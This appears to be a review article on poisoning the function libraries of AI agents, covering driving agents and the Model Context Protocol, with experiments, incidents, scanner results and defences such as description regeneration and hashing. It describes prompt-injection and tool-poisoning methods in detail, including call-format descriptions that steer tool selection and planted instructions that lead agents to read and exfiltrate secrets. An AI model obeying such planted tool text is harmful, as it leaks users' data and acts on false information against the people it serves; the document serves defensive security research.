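# How a poisoned function library misleads an AI agent

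## How an agent chooses a function and uses what it returns

A large language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot read a radar, look up today's weather or apply a brake. To make such tasks possible, developers run the model in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes a request for a piece of software, a program outside the model carries out the request, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. A model in such a loop is an agent. The pieces of software it can request are its functions, often called tools. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives web search in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as an everyday example. The function library is the shared list of these functions, with a name, a description and an input format for each.

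An attacker poisons a function library by planting an entry or altering an existing one. The agent may then call a function it should not have called, receive a false result, and draw a false conclusion from it. An agent driving a car, for example, might wrongly conclude that the road ahead is clear. None of this requires a fault in the model's reasoning, and the model's input looks much the same as it would with an unpoisoned library.

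### One honest call

AgentDriver (spelled Agent-Driver in the original paper) is a research system for driving that Mao, Ye and colleagues presented in *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Its library holds more than twenty functions, which rely on neural networks that process the car's sensor data. These networks detect objects, predict how they will move, estimate which patches of ground are occupied, and draw a map. The functions turn the networks' boxes, grids and coordinates into short text messages. The language model that chooses among the functions, a version of GPT-3.5, gets no camera images, so its only information about the road is the text the functions return.

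At the start, the context (all the text the model is given to produce its next output) holds general instructions and the car's current state. The system prompts the model to state whether it needs object detection. If the model answers yes, the system adds the descriptions of five detection functions to the context. The first function reports the leading object, the second reports everything within a 20 by 20 metre area around the car, and the third reports the objects in a 20 by 40 metre area in front. The fourth covers whatever range the model specifies. The fifth reports every object in the scene, and its description includes the advice "Always avoid using this function if there are other choices."

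Suppose the model picks the detector for the area in front. It writes a call, which is a few lines in a fixed format giving the function's name and its arguments, the inputs it should run on. (This function takes none.) A separate program reads the call and runs the function's code, which looks up what the detection network found. If the network found another car, the function returns that car's identifying number, position and size. If it found nothing, the function returns the word "None". The result goes into the model's context, and the model writes its conclusion, for instance that no object lies ahead and the car can hold its speed.

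The model reads a function's description and what it returns, but never its code. Ye and colleagues describe a tool as executable code, which stays on the application's side, and a description, which is all the model has to go on when it chooses. If the two disagree, the model can't tell from the library itself. It also can't tell from the return alone whether the function worked correctly, because a detector that missed a pedestrian returns the same "None" as a detector looking at an empty road.

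The meaning of such a short return also depends heavily on the function's description. In AgentDriver's library, "None" from the front detector means that no object is there. From the map functions it means that the location is outside the map, and from one of the prediction functions it can mean either that the object does not exist or that the network has no predicted position for it at that moment. *AgentThink* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later driving system, has a front detector with the same name as AgentDriver's, but its description gives the range as 10 by 20 metres. A model that reads "None" cannot measure the clear area, so it takes the size from the description.

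### Where outside text gets in

Text written by someone else reaches the model at two points, in the function's description before the call and in what the function returns after it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a study of twelve of the software packages and interfaces that developers build agents on, counts a third point. It treats the text describing a function's inputs, which the model uses while filling in the arguments, separately from the text describing the function. This section treats both as part of the description because both come from the library and arrive before anything has run.

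A function's description is in the context whether or not the model calls the function, so it can affect how the model chooses among all the functions on the list, including legitimate ones. A return arrives only after a call and can differ each time, so a developer who carefully read the library at installation has not checked what its functions will return. A function can return false information even if its description is accurate, and one with an exaggerated description can still work properly.

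It also matters whether the incoming text is an instruction, such as "Stop the car", or a statement of fact, such as "Nothing is there", which may be false. An instruction works only if the model complies, and the model may notice that it did not come from the user. Security researchers call instructions hidden in material an agent reads "indirect prompt injection", and most of the defences that Ye and colleagues review look for such instructions. A false statement contains no instruction to detect. A model that reads "None" and concludes that the road is clear is working as designed, but with bad information.

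Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction among descriptions. They call tool poisoning explicit when the description contains commands, and implicit when it merely makes a function look more capable or more relevant than it is. Implicit poisoning therefore involves claims about the function, while a false return usually contains a claim about the world, such as the state of the road, the weather, or the contents of a file. Someone reading the source code could refute a false claim about the function without being able to refute one about the world.

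The distinction between instructions and facts is useful, but legitimate function descriptions can also contain instructions. One of AgentDriver's descriptions advises the model to avoid the whole-scene detector, because the system's designers wanted the model to collect only what it needs. A filter that rejected every description containing a command would reject this one too.

### The Model Context Protocol

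Mao and colleagues wrote AgentDriver's library themselves, but many agents now get their functions from other parties, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in late 2024. In MCP, a server is a program that offers functions, and a client runs inside the application that contains the model. The client requests the server's list of functions, which gives each one's name, description and input format. The model chooses a function, and the client forwards the call to the server and brings back the result. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits in July 2026. Downloads are not a count of agents, but they give an idea of how common the arrangement has become.

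The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server's list of functions change over time. If a server declares a format for its returns, they must match it, and clients should check that they do. This check catches malformed data but not false data, because any number would pass for a weather function that promises a temperature as a number. Servers must also sanitise their outputs, which leaves the duty with the party whose outputs may be in doubt. Clients must distrust the optional labels describing a function's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, and a person should always be able to refuse a call, which is more practical with an office assistant than with an agent driving a car in traffic. For returns from outside systems, a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends treating anything that counts as external for a function as a possible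 source of untrusted content.

### AgentDriver and AgentThink

Much of the evidence on driving comes from two systems that Long and Li (2025) rebuilt for their experiments in *FuncPoison*. Both versions differ somewhat from the originals.

In the original AgentDriver, collecting information is only the first stage. The system next searches a text memory of traffic rules and past driving scenes for the scene most like the present one. A reasoning step then lists the objects that matter and their likely effects, a planning step chooses one of 31 manoeuvres (changing to the left lane while slowing down, say), and a separately trained copy of the model writes out six positions for the car over the next three seconds. Mao and colleagues write the stages as functions of one another. With *O* for the information the library returned, *M* for what the memory supplied, *R* for the reasoning, *P* for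 the plan, τ for the trajectory and *F* for the language model:

*R* = *F*(*O*, *M*)

*P* = *F*(*O*, *M*, *R*)

τ = *F*(*O*, *M*, *R*, *P*)

*O* appears in every line. It also affects *M*, because the memory search uses the collected information as its query. The later stages therefore base the trajectory on several sources, but the information those sources provide about the present scene traces back to the same few function returns.

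Once the trajectory is finished, a function checks it for collisions against the map of occupied ground. If it finds one, an ordinary optimisation routine shifts the path. In a version of AgentDriver trained on a tenth of the data, this step cut the average collision rate from 0.35 to 0.23 per cent. The check does not rely on the language model's conclusions, and a false return from the detector alone would leave the map intact. But the collision checker is also in the function library, so it could be poisoned too.

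Long and Li treat this system as four agents, named perception, memory, reasoning and planning, although Mao and colleagues used the same model with different prompts for everything except the final trajectory. Only the perception agent calls functions. It sends its result both to the planning agent, for a quick response, and to the memory agent, which adds past experience and rules. The reasoning agent combines the two, and the planning agent reads everything and decides. Three of the four agents therefore get their information about the road only from what another agent has written. Long and Li's outline of the pipeline ends with the planning agent's result and does not mention the collision check.

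AgentThink began as a single vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Zhong and colleagues trained it on worked examples that break a driving question into steps. Each step contains a smaller question, a choice of function, and a flag for uncertainty. If the model can answer from its own knowledge, the step includes the answer and the flag is off. Otherwise, the flag is on and the answer is left blank for a function to supply. The function library is modeled on AgentDriver's, with extra functions for handling images, such as cropping and depth estimation.

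A second round of training rewarded the model for correct answers, well-ordered steps and good use of functions, which included working their outputs coherently into its reasoning. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice driving questions rose from 37.81 per cent for the untrained model to 71.35 per cent. Without the reward for function use, it reached 64.58 per cent. Learning to rely on function outputs evidently improves accuracy when the outputs are good. The reward had no component for doubting bad outputs, and Zhong and colleagues did not measure whether this training makes a model more credulous.

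Long and Li split AgentThink into pairs of agents that take turns. A thinking agent works out what information is needed, then a function agent picks a function from the library and runs it. The result goes into the next round of thinking, until the last thinking agent produces a plan. The split may have removed the original model's ability to compare a detector's output with the camera image, because Long and Li describe their thinking agents as language models that interpret what the function agents return.

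These are research prototypes. Mao and colleagues tested theirs on recorded drives and in a simulator, and could not determine whether it would run fast enough for a real car. Zhong and colleagues also worked offline or in simulation, and their licence forbids using the model in safety-critical vehicles without further validation. Researchers still use this design. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), a driving model also requests functions through structured actions of permitted types, and is instructed to check its short-term memory before calling any.

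Shaikh and Montaruli recount that the security firm Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning in a desktop assistant and a code editor in April 2025. Long and Li applied the idea to driving agents that September. Their attacker can only add functions to the shared library or rewrite the descriptions in it, much as someone might tamper with a software package that other developers install, and cannot change the model's weights or standing instructions.

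## How a poisoned entry gets into a trusted library, and what keeps it out

### What the attacker controls

In FuncPoison, Long and Li assume the attacker can add functions to the library or edit descriptions, but cannot change the language model. The attacker aims to make the car plan a wrong path while everything looks normal from the outside.

Under a strict reading of the threat model, the attacker can't do everything the attack requires. Editing a description changes what the model reads about a function, but not what the function does. If someone rewrites the text attached to a front detector, the detector's code still runs and reports the pedestrian. Yet in the second stage of their attack, Long and Li assume that the function the agent calls is the attacker's own and returns whatever the attacker wants. Their comparison with earlier attacks lists function descriptions as FuncPoison's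 target, and tool outputs as the target of a different attack, AgentPoison.

The notation of Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a study of malicious tools from a security conference in February 2026, makes the gap easier to see. They write a tool as *t* = (*d*, *f*, *arg*), where *d* is the description, *f* the code and *arg* the inputs it accepts. An agent with context *S*ᵢ then does two things:

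*T*ᵢ = select(*S*ᵢ, *D*)

*s*ᵢ = exec(*T*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ)

*D* is the set of all descriptions, *T*ᵢ is what the agent selects, and *s*ᵢ is the output, which joins the context. The first line doesn't use the code *f*. Someone who edits only *d* can therefore influence which functions run, but must also control *f* or the data it works on to decide what those functions return. Li and colleagues give their attacker all three parts of the malicious tool.

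Long and Li's attacker would have them too if a newly added function arrives with its own code. Their account of the attack supports that reading, which makes the attacker considerably more powerful than one who can only edit descriptions.

A description can produce a wrong answer by itself if it contains an instruction that the model obeys. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a cryptocurrency price lookup whose description told the model to lower the price before reporting it. The model obeyed and the user got a wrong price, though a scanner or the model itself might have noticed the instruction.

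### Whether such an attacker has already won

One objection is that an attacker who can put code into a car's software has little reason to mislead a language model, because they could presumably interfere with the planner or the controls directly. Microsoft raised a similar objection when Shaikh and Montaruli reported a weakness in AutoGen, its framework for building agents. The company replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted.

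The objection is a good one when a function runs in the same program as the agent and has the same permissions. In a self-contained car whose manufacturer wrote every function, an intruder who can replace the detector can do many other things, and the agent's trust in the detector is a minor part of the problem. Long and Li defend their assumption by pointing out that developers don't always audit the external libraries they use. This explains how an attacker might get in, but not why the attacker would tamper only with the library.

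It is much weaker when the function runs on someone else's machine. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's machine, from remote ones, which run on the provider's. A malicious local server can execute harmful code as soon as it starts. Unless the client has a security flaw, the operator of a remote server can only receive the model's arguments and send back text, so descriptions and returns may be the operator's only way to affect what the agent does. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, puts a local function in much the same position. The framework smolagents offers one, and Shaikh and Montaruli point out that it limits the damage code can do but doesn't filter the text that reaches the model.

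A false return is also harder to recognise as an attack than most of the alternatives. Code that steals files has to open them and send them somewhere, and security software looks for that behaviour. Ye and colleagues leave malicious code out of their work partly because existing scanners can find it before installation. A detector that returns "None" when a pedestrian is ahead opens no private files and contacts no strange address. Li and colleagues add that an attacker can keep the deciding logic on a remote server, so that the installed code only forwards a request and passes on the answer. Even an attacker with wider access might prefer false returns because they are harder to detect.

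How well the reply defends the driving scenario depends on where a car's functions run. AgentDriver and AgentThink use functions supplied by their own researchers, so for now the reply applies better to office and coding agents than to cars.

### Registries, packages and updates

Most people find MCP servers through public catalogues. Song and colleagues looked at three large ones. In June 2025, Smithery.ai listed more than 7,000 servers, MCP.so more than 13,000 and Glama more than 5,000. Each listing only links to the software, which is kept in a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the project's owner can change it.

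Song and colleagues tested what the catalogues check by submitting a weather server with a suspicious function hidden in its code. The server's documentation stated that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three catalogues accepted it, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". A scanner would have found no harmful operation in the hidden function, because it did nothing harmful, but anyone who read the documentation would have known about the simulation.

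They then asked twenty participants, most of them developers, researchers or students, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock catalogue of thirteen, four of which were malicious. Fifteen picked at least one malicious server. When the researchers disclosed that there were four and asked participants to find them, one person found them all and eight found none, although fourteen had examined the source code. The participants knew that the catalogue was a simulation, which may have made them careless when choosing servers, but that doesn't explain why they did poorly when asked only to find the malicious ones.

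Developers can also import an unwanted function along with useful ones. Li and colleagues note that the documentation of LangChain, a widely used framework, recommends importing whole toolkits rather than picking individual tools. Volunteers contribute many of these tools under review guidelines that weren't designed for security. Some platforms, including Hugging Face, let developers publish tools without any vetting.

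An entry can also change after someone has approved it. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a server that is harmless until people trust it and then becomes malicious. Zhao and colleagues describe configurations that make the host application (the program the user runs, which contains the model) fetch the latest version of a server at every launch. The code that runs may therefore differ from the code the user inspected. The operator of a remote server can change its code without the user downloading anything.

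Researchers have only recently started to measure how often entries change, which affects how often they need to be checked. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compares successive versions of servers across the whole official MCP registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracks registry descriptions over 89 days. Earlier surveys, including an audit of 67,057 servers in six registries, did not measure change over time. The 89-day study covers only the text in the registry, but an agent gets its list of functions from the live server, and no one has measured how quickly those lists change.

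*Exposed by Design* (2026) ran scans of the open internet in July 2026 and confirmed about 640 active servers. A tool that fully audited 414 of them reported tool poisoning on 47 and signs of supply-chain problems on 14. These are not confirmed attacks, and some of the 47 may be harmless, since honest descriptions sometimes contain commands too. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that one scan confirmed, 193 were missing from the next scan three days later.

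### Reported incidents

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues only threats to MCP that someone has demonstrated in a laboratory or carried out in practice. It highlights two cases. In the first, from early 2025, attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub projects. A developer's assistant read one of these files through a GitHub function, and the text in it led the assistant to take sensitive data from private projects and send it out. The second is a flaw in a client package called mcp-remote, listed publicly as CVE-2025-6514. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer, and according to Shen and colleagues it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments.

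Neither case involved a function returning a false result. The GitHub function correctly passed on a file that contained hostile instructions, which led to data theft. The mcp-remote flaw let an attacker execute commands, though its disclosure does not show that anyone exploited it. The flaw does qualify the reply to Microsoft's objection, because a fault in the client can let a remote operator do much more than send text.

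Shen and colleagues also cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in the Smithery and Glama catalogues. Ye and colleagues collected seven publicly available examples of tool poisoning. The descriptions targeted key files or emails, redirected messages, or pushed the model towards a particular tool. None depended on a function returning false data.

In experiments, Li and colleagues built a helper function for a YouTube search tool that could replace the user's search terms, so that the agent received results on a subject the attacker chose. They then automated the process for 66 real tools from the LangChain and Llama-Index frameworks. They inserted a malicious tool into the agent's work alongside at least 75 per cent of these tools, and in 68 per cent of those cases could also corrupt the information.

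The incidents on record involve stolen data and unauthorised commands, while the evidence for deliberately false data comes from experiments. This may be partly because false data is harder to notice. Theft can leave a trace, such as a message to an unfamiliar address, but a wrong answer from a function looks like an ordinary error. The lack of known cases of false data is therefore only slightly reassuring.

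### Scanning, pinning and unique names

The simplest defence is to inspect each description before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for patterns typical of instructions, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios in their study and wrongly flagged nine (7.2 per cent) of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. The instruction check accounted for every detection. In the other 25 scenarios, the hostile text was either outside the description or in a form the patterns did not match.

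Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that included advice to use a neighbouring tool instead, much like AgentDriver's advice to avoid the whole-scene detector.

Scanners that people already use have similar trouble. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve types of attack, and ran two popular scanners on them. The first, mcp-scan, mainly examines descriptions. It caught four servers, all with poisoned descriptions. It also has to start a server to scan it, which runs any harmful start-up code. The second, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the source code and configuration. It found all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned descriptions and two of the ten that attacked through what they returned. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost around 50 cents. The tests used GPT-4o,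 and a newer model might do better.

Another defence is to check whether an entry has changed since the client first saw it. When it first connects, the client hashes each entry's description and input format, producing a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. On later connections it computes the hash again, and warns the user or refuses the entry if the hash has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this against rug pulls. A digital signature adds proof of who published the entry. MCP does not require one, and Shen and colleagues note that trust in a server is based only on its web address or its location on the user's disk.

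Hashes and signatures protect only entries that were sound when published. If an attacker published the entry, the hash matches the poisoned version and the signature correctly identifies its publisher. The protection also depends on where the code runs. Pinning a local package to one version keeps both its code and its description from changing. With a remote server, the client can hash only the text it receives, so the operator can change the code and the hash will still match.

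Legitimate updates also trigger the alarm, and someone has to decide how to handle each one. In Song and colleagues' interviews, nine of the twenty participants said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests carefully after the first few uses. Five habitually let the application approve actions automatically.

Refusing duplicate names takes less effort and needs no judgement. If a new server offers a function with the same name as an existing one, the framework Pydantic AI reports an error and does not register it. Fourteen of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios reused a legitimate name, and in Pydantic AI these failed before reaching any model. Overall, 16.6 per cent of attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded, compared with 23.4 to 26.1 per cent for nine other configurations. This comparison somewhat overstates the check's benefit, because for five of the frameworks the researchers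 merged the two lists themselves and kept the malicious entry whenever names collided. The check also doesn't block names that are merely similar, such as that of Zhao and colleagues' fake payment server, which includes the word "official".

### Writing the description from the code

The defences so far keep the publisher's description and check it for signs of trouble. Ye and colleagues' TRUSTDESC, from April 2026, replaces the description with one generated from the function's code. A publisher's false claim about what the function does then can't directly enter the context, even if it is politely worded and contains no command.

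TRUSTDESC first finds where the function's code begins and follows every call from there, discarding parts that can never run. This matters because servers often share code among several functions. In one example, a paper-search function used shared code that could filter by year, but never passed it a year. A language model reading all the code might wrongly conclude that the function can filter by year.

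A model then writes a description from what remains. Since a dishonest developer could hide persuasive text in the code, TRUSTDESC removes all comments, cuts variable and function names to twenty characters, and uses another model to filter out promotional words. Finally, for each testable claim in the new description, a model invents a task, an agent carries it out, and another model judges from the logs whether the claim held. For example, the draft description of a spreadsheet function claimed that the function would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test run produced an error, so TRUSTDESC removed the claim.

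Ye and colleagues evaluated the system on 52 functions from twelve MCP servers, with four tasks for each function. An agent completed 175 of the 208 tasks (84.1 per cent) with the original descriptions and 182.5 (87.7 per cent) with the generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. This is a gain of 3.6 percentage points, which the paper's headline gives as a relative improvement of 4.3 per cent. The result is encouraging because security measures often make a system less useful. One reason for the improvement may be that many of the original descriptions were poor. Seven of the 52 did not explain their arguments at all, and only sixteen were complete and detailed. With the cheapest commercial model, a new description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

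The security results are promising but rest on less evidence. None of the hostile instructions or misleading terms from the seven published attacks mentioned above survived into the new descriptions, but Ye and colleagues checked this by reading the descriptions, without running an agent on them. They also tested an attacker who renames variables and functions in the code to make a tool sound better than an equally good rival. Over fifteen rounds, the agent chose the altered tool between 44.7 and 67.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be chance. The rate did not trend upward, so the attacker was not improving, although the highest figure is well above chance.

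TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so Ye and colleagues exclude remote and closed-source functions. They drew twenty servers at random for the evaluation and dropped eight that were remote or required a paid account. They also assume that the code itself is not malicious. Their defence covers an attacker who can edit descriptions, which is the power that Long and Li describe, but not one who also controls what the function returns.

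### Twelve frameworks and five rejected reports

Whether any of these defences reaches users depends largely on the frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's plain programming interface for comparison, and found no intentional check on descriptions in any of them. The text goes from the server into the model's context unchanged. None of the frameworks looks for instructions or encoded text, limits the length, or compares a description with an earlier version.

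Some frameworks have features that protect less than they appear to. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but does not inspect the description that prompted it. Pydantic AI checks that a function's inputs have the right structure, but accepts any text as a description. AG2 had the lowest attack success rate, 4.6 per cent, because its call-execution component rarely completed the outgoing transmission. The models still requested the transmission, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened framework.

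Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates within three percentage points of one another. A chi-squared test, which compares counts across groups, found no sign of a difference among them (*p* = 0.91). Shaikh and Montaruli treat this result as descriptive only, because every framework faced the same models and scenarios, so the results are not independent. The choice of model mattered far more, with success rates ranging from 0.4 to 49.7 per cent. All these figures are for attempts to make an agent hand over data. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often an agent accepts a false return value as true.

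Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit answered that the host application should protect against rug pulls by reviewing calls. LangChain said its library should pass on exactly what a server supplies and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It closed a second report, about input checks the library skipped, saying the software was working as intended. Microsoft answered that it treats connected servers as trusted, as does Deepset, which makes the framework Haystack. Deepset expects users to vet servers as they would any other outside service, but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

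Each answer is defensible on its own. A library that dropped or rewrote descriptions would break some legitimate functions, as the scanner's false alarms suggest. But together, the answers leave the work of catching poisoned entries to whoever comes next, which for deepset is the user. In Song and colleagues' study, only one user in twenty could find all the malicious servers after being warned that they were there.

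### Official guidance

The security foundation OWASP publishes a list, still in beta, of the ten main risks in MCP. Tool poisoning is third, and software supply chain attacks, including tampering with the packages a server depends on, are fourth. Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* summarises the advice on tool poisoning as signing the lists of functions, monitoring the agent for unusual behaviour while it runs, and treating both descriptions and outputs as untrusted.

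The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in May 2026, which its announcement (NSA, 2026) credits to the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI services, already used in production by organisations in several industries. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited audit logs among the guidance's concerns. The article also quotes an acknowledgement in MCP's specification that the protocol cannot itself enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety. Better approval procedures and logs would help an organisation control what enters its library and reconstruct what went wrong afterwards, but an agent could not use them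 to check whether the answer it has just received is true.

### Accurate entries with false returns

A front detector can pass every check above and still return "None" when a pedestrian is in the road. If it runs remotely, the operator may have changed the code since the last inspection. If it relies on an outside source, that source may be wrong. Song and colleagues treat attacks through outside sources as a separate category, in which the function and its description are harmless but the material the function fetches is not. Their experiments used hidden instructions, but a harmless function will also pass on a false reading.

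A signature proves who published the detector and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show whether the road is clear. TRUSTDESC comes closer to checking the detector's output because it examines the code. If a detector's code always returned "None", the generated description might well reveal it, but Ye and colleagues exclude such functions, so their results do not cover this case. The test runs can show that a function returns an object's position in the promised format, but the judging model would need another source of information about the road to check whether the position is right.

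Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that their own scanner has this limit. They recommend combining the scanner with change detection and validation of what functions return. That validation has to happen after every call the agent makes.

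## How a description steers which function the agent calls

A poisoned detector has no effect until an agent calls it. AgentDriver's context lists five detection functions, so an attacker who adds a sixth still needs the model to choose it over the five legitimate ones. The model chooses from the descriptions alone, so anyone who writes a description has some influence over the choice.

### Praise, limits and list order

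A description can influence the agent's choice without hidden instructions. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested plain sales language on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model received a request and two function listings, each with a name and description, and had to call exactly one function. The listings differed in only one way, such as a few added phrases of praise that made no checkable claim. Wang fixed the hypotheses and main analysis in advance and ran every pair in both orders.

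Praise in a function's description raised its share of the calls by 44 percentage points in nano and 43 in mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single phrase of praise. List order had a larger effect than either. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 points higher than the second's.

Neither model ever picked a function whose description ruled out the region or language in the request, with or without praise. Numerical limits were less effective at preventing unsuitable choices. When a function's stated limit was too small for the task (too few recipients for an email, for example), nano picked it in 16 per cent of trials without praise and 51 per cent with it. Praise raised mini's rate from 0 to 21 per cent. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so this result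 is less secure than the main one. It may still matter for driving, because AgentDriver's detectors differ mainly in the size of the area they cover.

Nano picked the capable function in 88 per cent of trials when the limits were listed in separate fields with no sales text, compared with 49 per cent when the same limits appeared in prose alongside praise for the weaker function. With prose but no praise, the figure was 84 per cent, so removing the praise accounted for most of the improvement. Warning the model was less useful. In an earlier exploratory test of five models, a notice that some functions came from commercial partners changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices. Wang describes the preregistered results as provisional until raters who don't know the hypotheses have assessed the phrases.

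*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports a similar effect in GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Editing only a function's description made the models use it more than seven times as often as competing functions that were otherwise identical but kept their original descriptions.

### A tendency to repeat

A description can also affect the model simply by putting certain words in its context. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that tokens already in the context become more probable even when they have nothing to do with the question. In one example, putting the random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

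Niu and colleagues linked the effect to 3 to 10 per cent of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When they set those heads' outputs to zero, the effect largely disappeared. Earlier researchers had identified other heads, called induction heads, that copy whole sequences. If the context contains A followed by B, these heads make B more likely the next time A appears.

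The experiments did not involve function calls, though calls seem well suited to this kind of copying because a call is short, follows a fixed format and contains the function's name. The models were GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The increases in probability were large in relative terms but often started from near zero. A token whose probability rises a hundredfold from one in 100,000 still has only a one in 1,000 chance of appearing.

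### FuncPoison's selection experiment

Long and Li propose three reasons why a poisoned description can steer an agent's choice. First, the agent relies entirely on descriptions and may treat text inside one as a worked example of what to do. Second, the agent has to write its calls in a fixed format, so if a description contains text in that format, the model may reproduce it. Third, models trained to follow instructions have seen many correctly formatted calls, and Long and Li think this makes them more likely to choose functions whose descriptions look like calls, even when another function fits the task better.

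In a test on AgentDriver, the agent called a function with a normal description in 18.3 per cent of cases. Describing the function with a misleading statement raised the rate to 34.5 per cent, and describing it with text resembling the system's own call format raised it to 98 per cent.

The effect on selection is striking. In this system, someone who could change only the text in the library could take a function from occasional to almost constant use. The call rate doesn't show whether the agent also called an unpoisoned function, whose output might have contradicted the poisoned function's. Long and Li also don't report how many calls each percentage is based on.

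They go further and say that the results provide "a causal explanation" for the strength of the attack. The experiment can't support that, because the descriptions differed in more than their format. The one that imitated a call also told the model to make the call and repeated the function's name. Any of these differences might account for some of the increase. A model that just followed the instruction would produce the same 98 per cent as one that had learned to prefer familiar formats. The first proposed reason is hardly in doubt, but the experiment doesn't distinguish the other two from the model following an instruction.

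Long and Li also observed only the agent's outputs. To establish a cause inside a model, researchers usually have to change something there and see whether the behaviour changes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, did this for the choice between functions. They used the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each token, and recorded it at the end of two or three example requests for each function. Averaging these gave one vector per function, written *h̄*. To push the model from function *a* towards function *b*, they added a scaled difference between the two vectors to the hidden state for a new request:

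*h* ← *h* + α(*h̄*ᵦ − *h̄*ₐ)

Here *h̄*ₐ and *h̄*ᵦ are the vectors for functions *a* and *b*, and α sets the strength of the push. Across eight open models, the push switched the call to the intended function in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of 210 pairs, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result. In the last layer, the push mostly just made the first part of the new function's name more likely. In the middle layers of the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, it switched more calls than raising the name's score did, which suggests that the model makes part of the choice before it starts producing the name.

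*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines the earlier decision of whether to call any function. It identifies a direction in the hidden state that governs this decision, and finds that the prompt surrounding a request makes the model more likely to call a function, while the content of the request can suppress that tendency. This fits the idea that a familiar setting encourages calls, but neither study involved poisoned descriptions. Confirming Long and Li's third reason would require finding what in the model responds to call-like formatting, removing it, and showing that the preference disappears.

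### Planted instructions in 2026

Long and Li's AgentDriver runs on versions of GPT-3.5, now several generations old. The broadest measurements on newer models come from Shaikh and Montaruli, who in July 2026 tried their 45 attack scenarios on 18 models across the twelve frameworks and interfaces, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, the attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of cases.

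In a typical scenario, the agent had a harmless task and access to two servers. One offered ordinary functions for handling files and web requests. The other was malicious, and the text it supplied contained an instruction, usually to read a planted file containing a secret and send the contents to an address the researchers controlled. The researchers logged every request to that address and counted an attack as successful if one arrived. They also counted it as successful if the agent sent a call that contained the address or the secret, or that read the planted file. They did not count calls that the model wrote but the framework never sent.

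In 255 of the 2,113 successes, the secret reached the researchers' address, and in another 487 a call reached the address without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent sent a hostile call but nothing arrived, mostly because of how the experiment was set up. In 1,067 of these cases, the agent called a function on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a placeholder without contacting the address. Another 290 were attempts to read the planted file, which don't involve the network. The headline rate therefore measures how often agents acted on a planted instruction, and only about an eighth of the successes were completed thefts.

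The measurements look internally reliable. Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict. When they ran the whole set twice, the overall rates differed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5 per cent of individual combinations gave the same verdict both times.

Claude Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate, with two successful attacks in 465 scored cases (0.4 per cent), and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest, with 245 in 493 (49.7 per cent). The figure for Fable 5 excludes runs in which the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model wrote anything. Even if every blocked run were counted as a successful attack, the rate would be 13.5 per cent.

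| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

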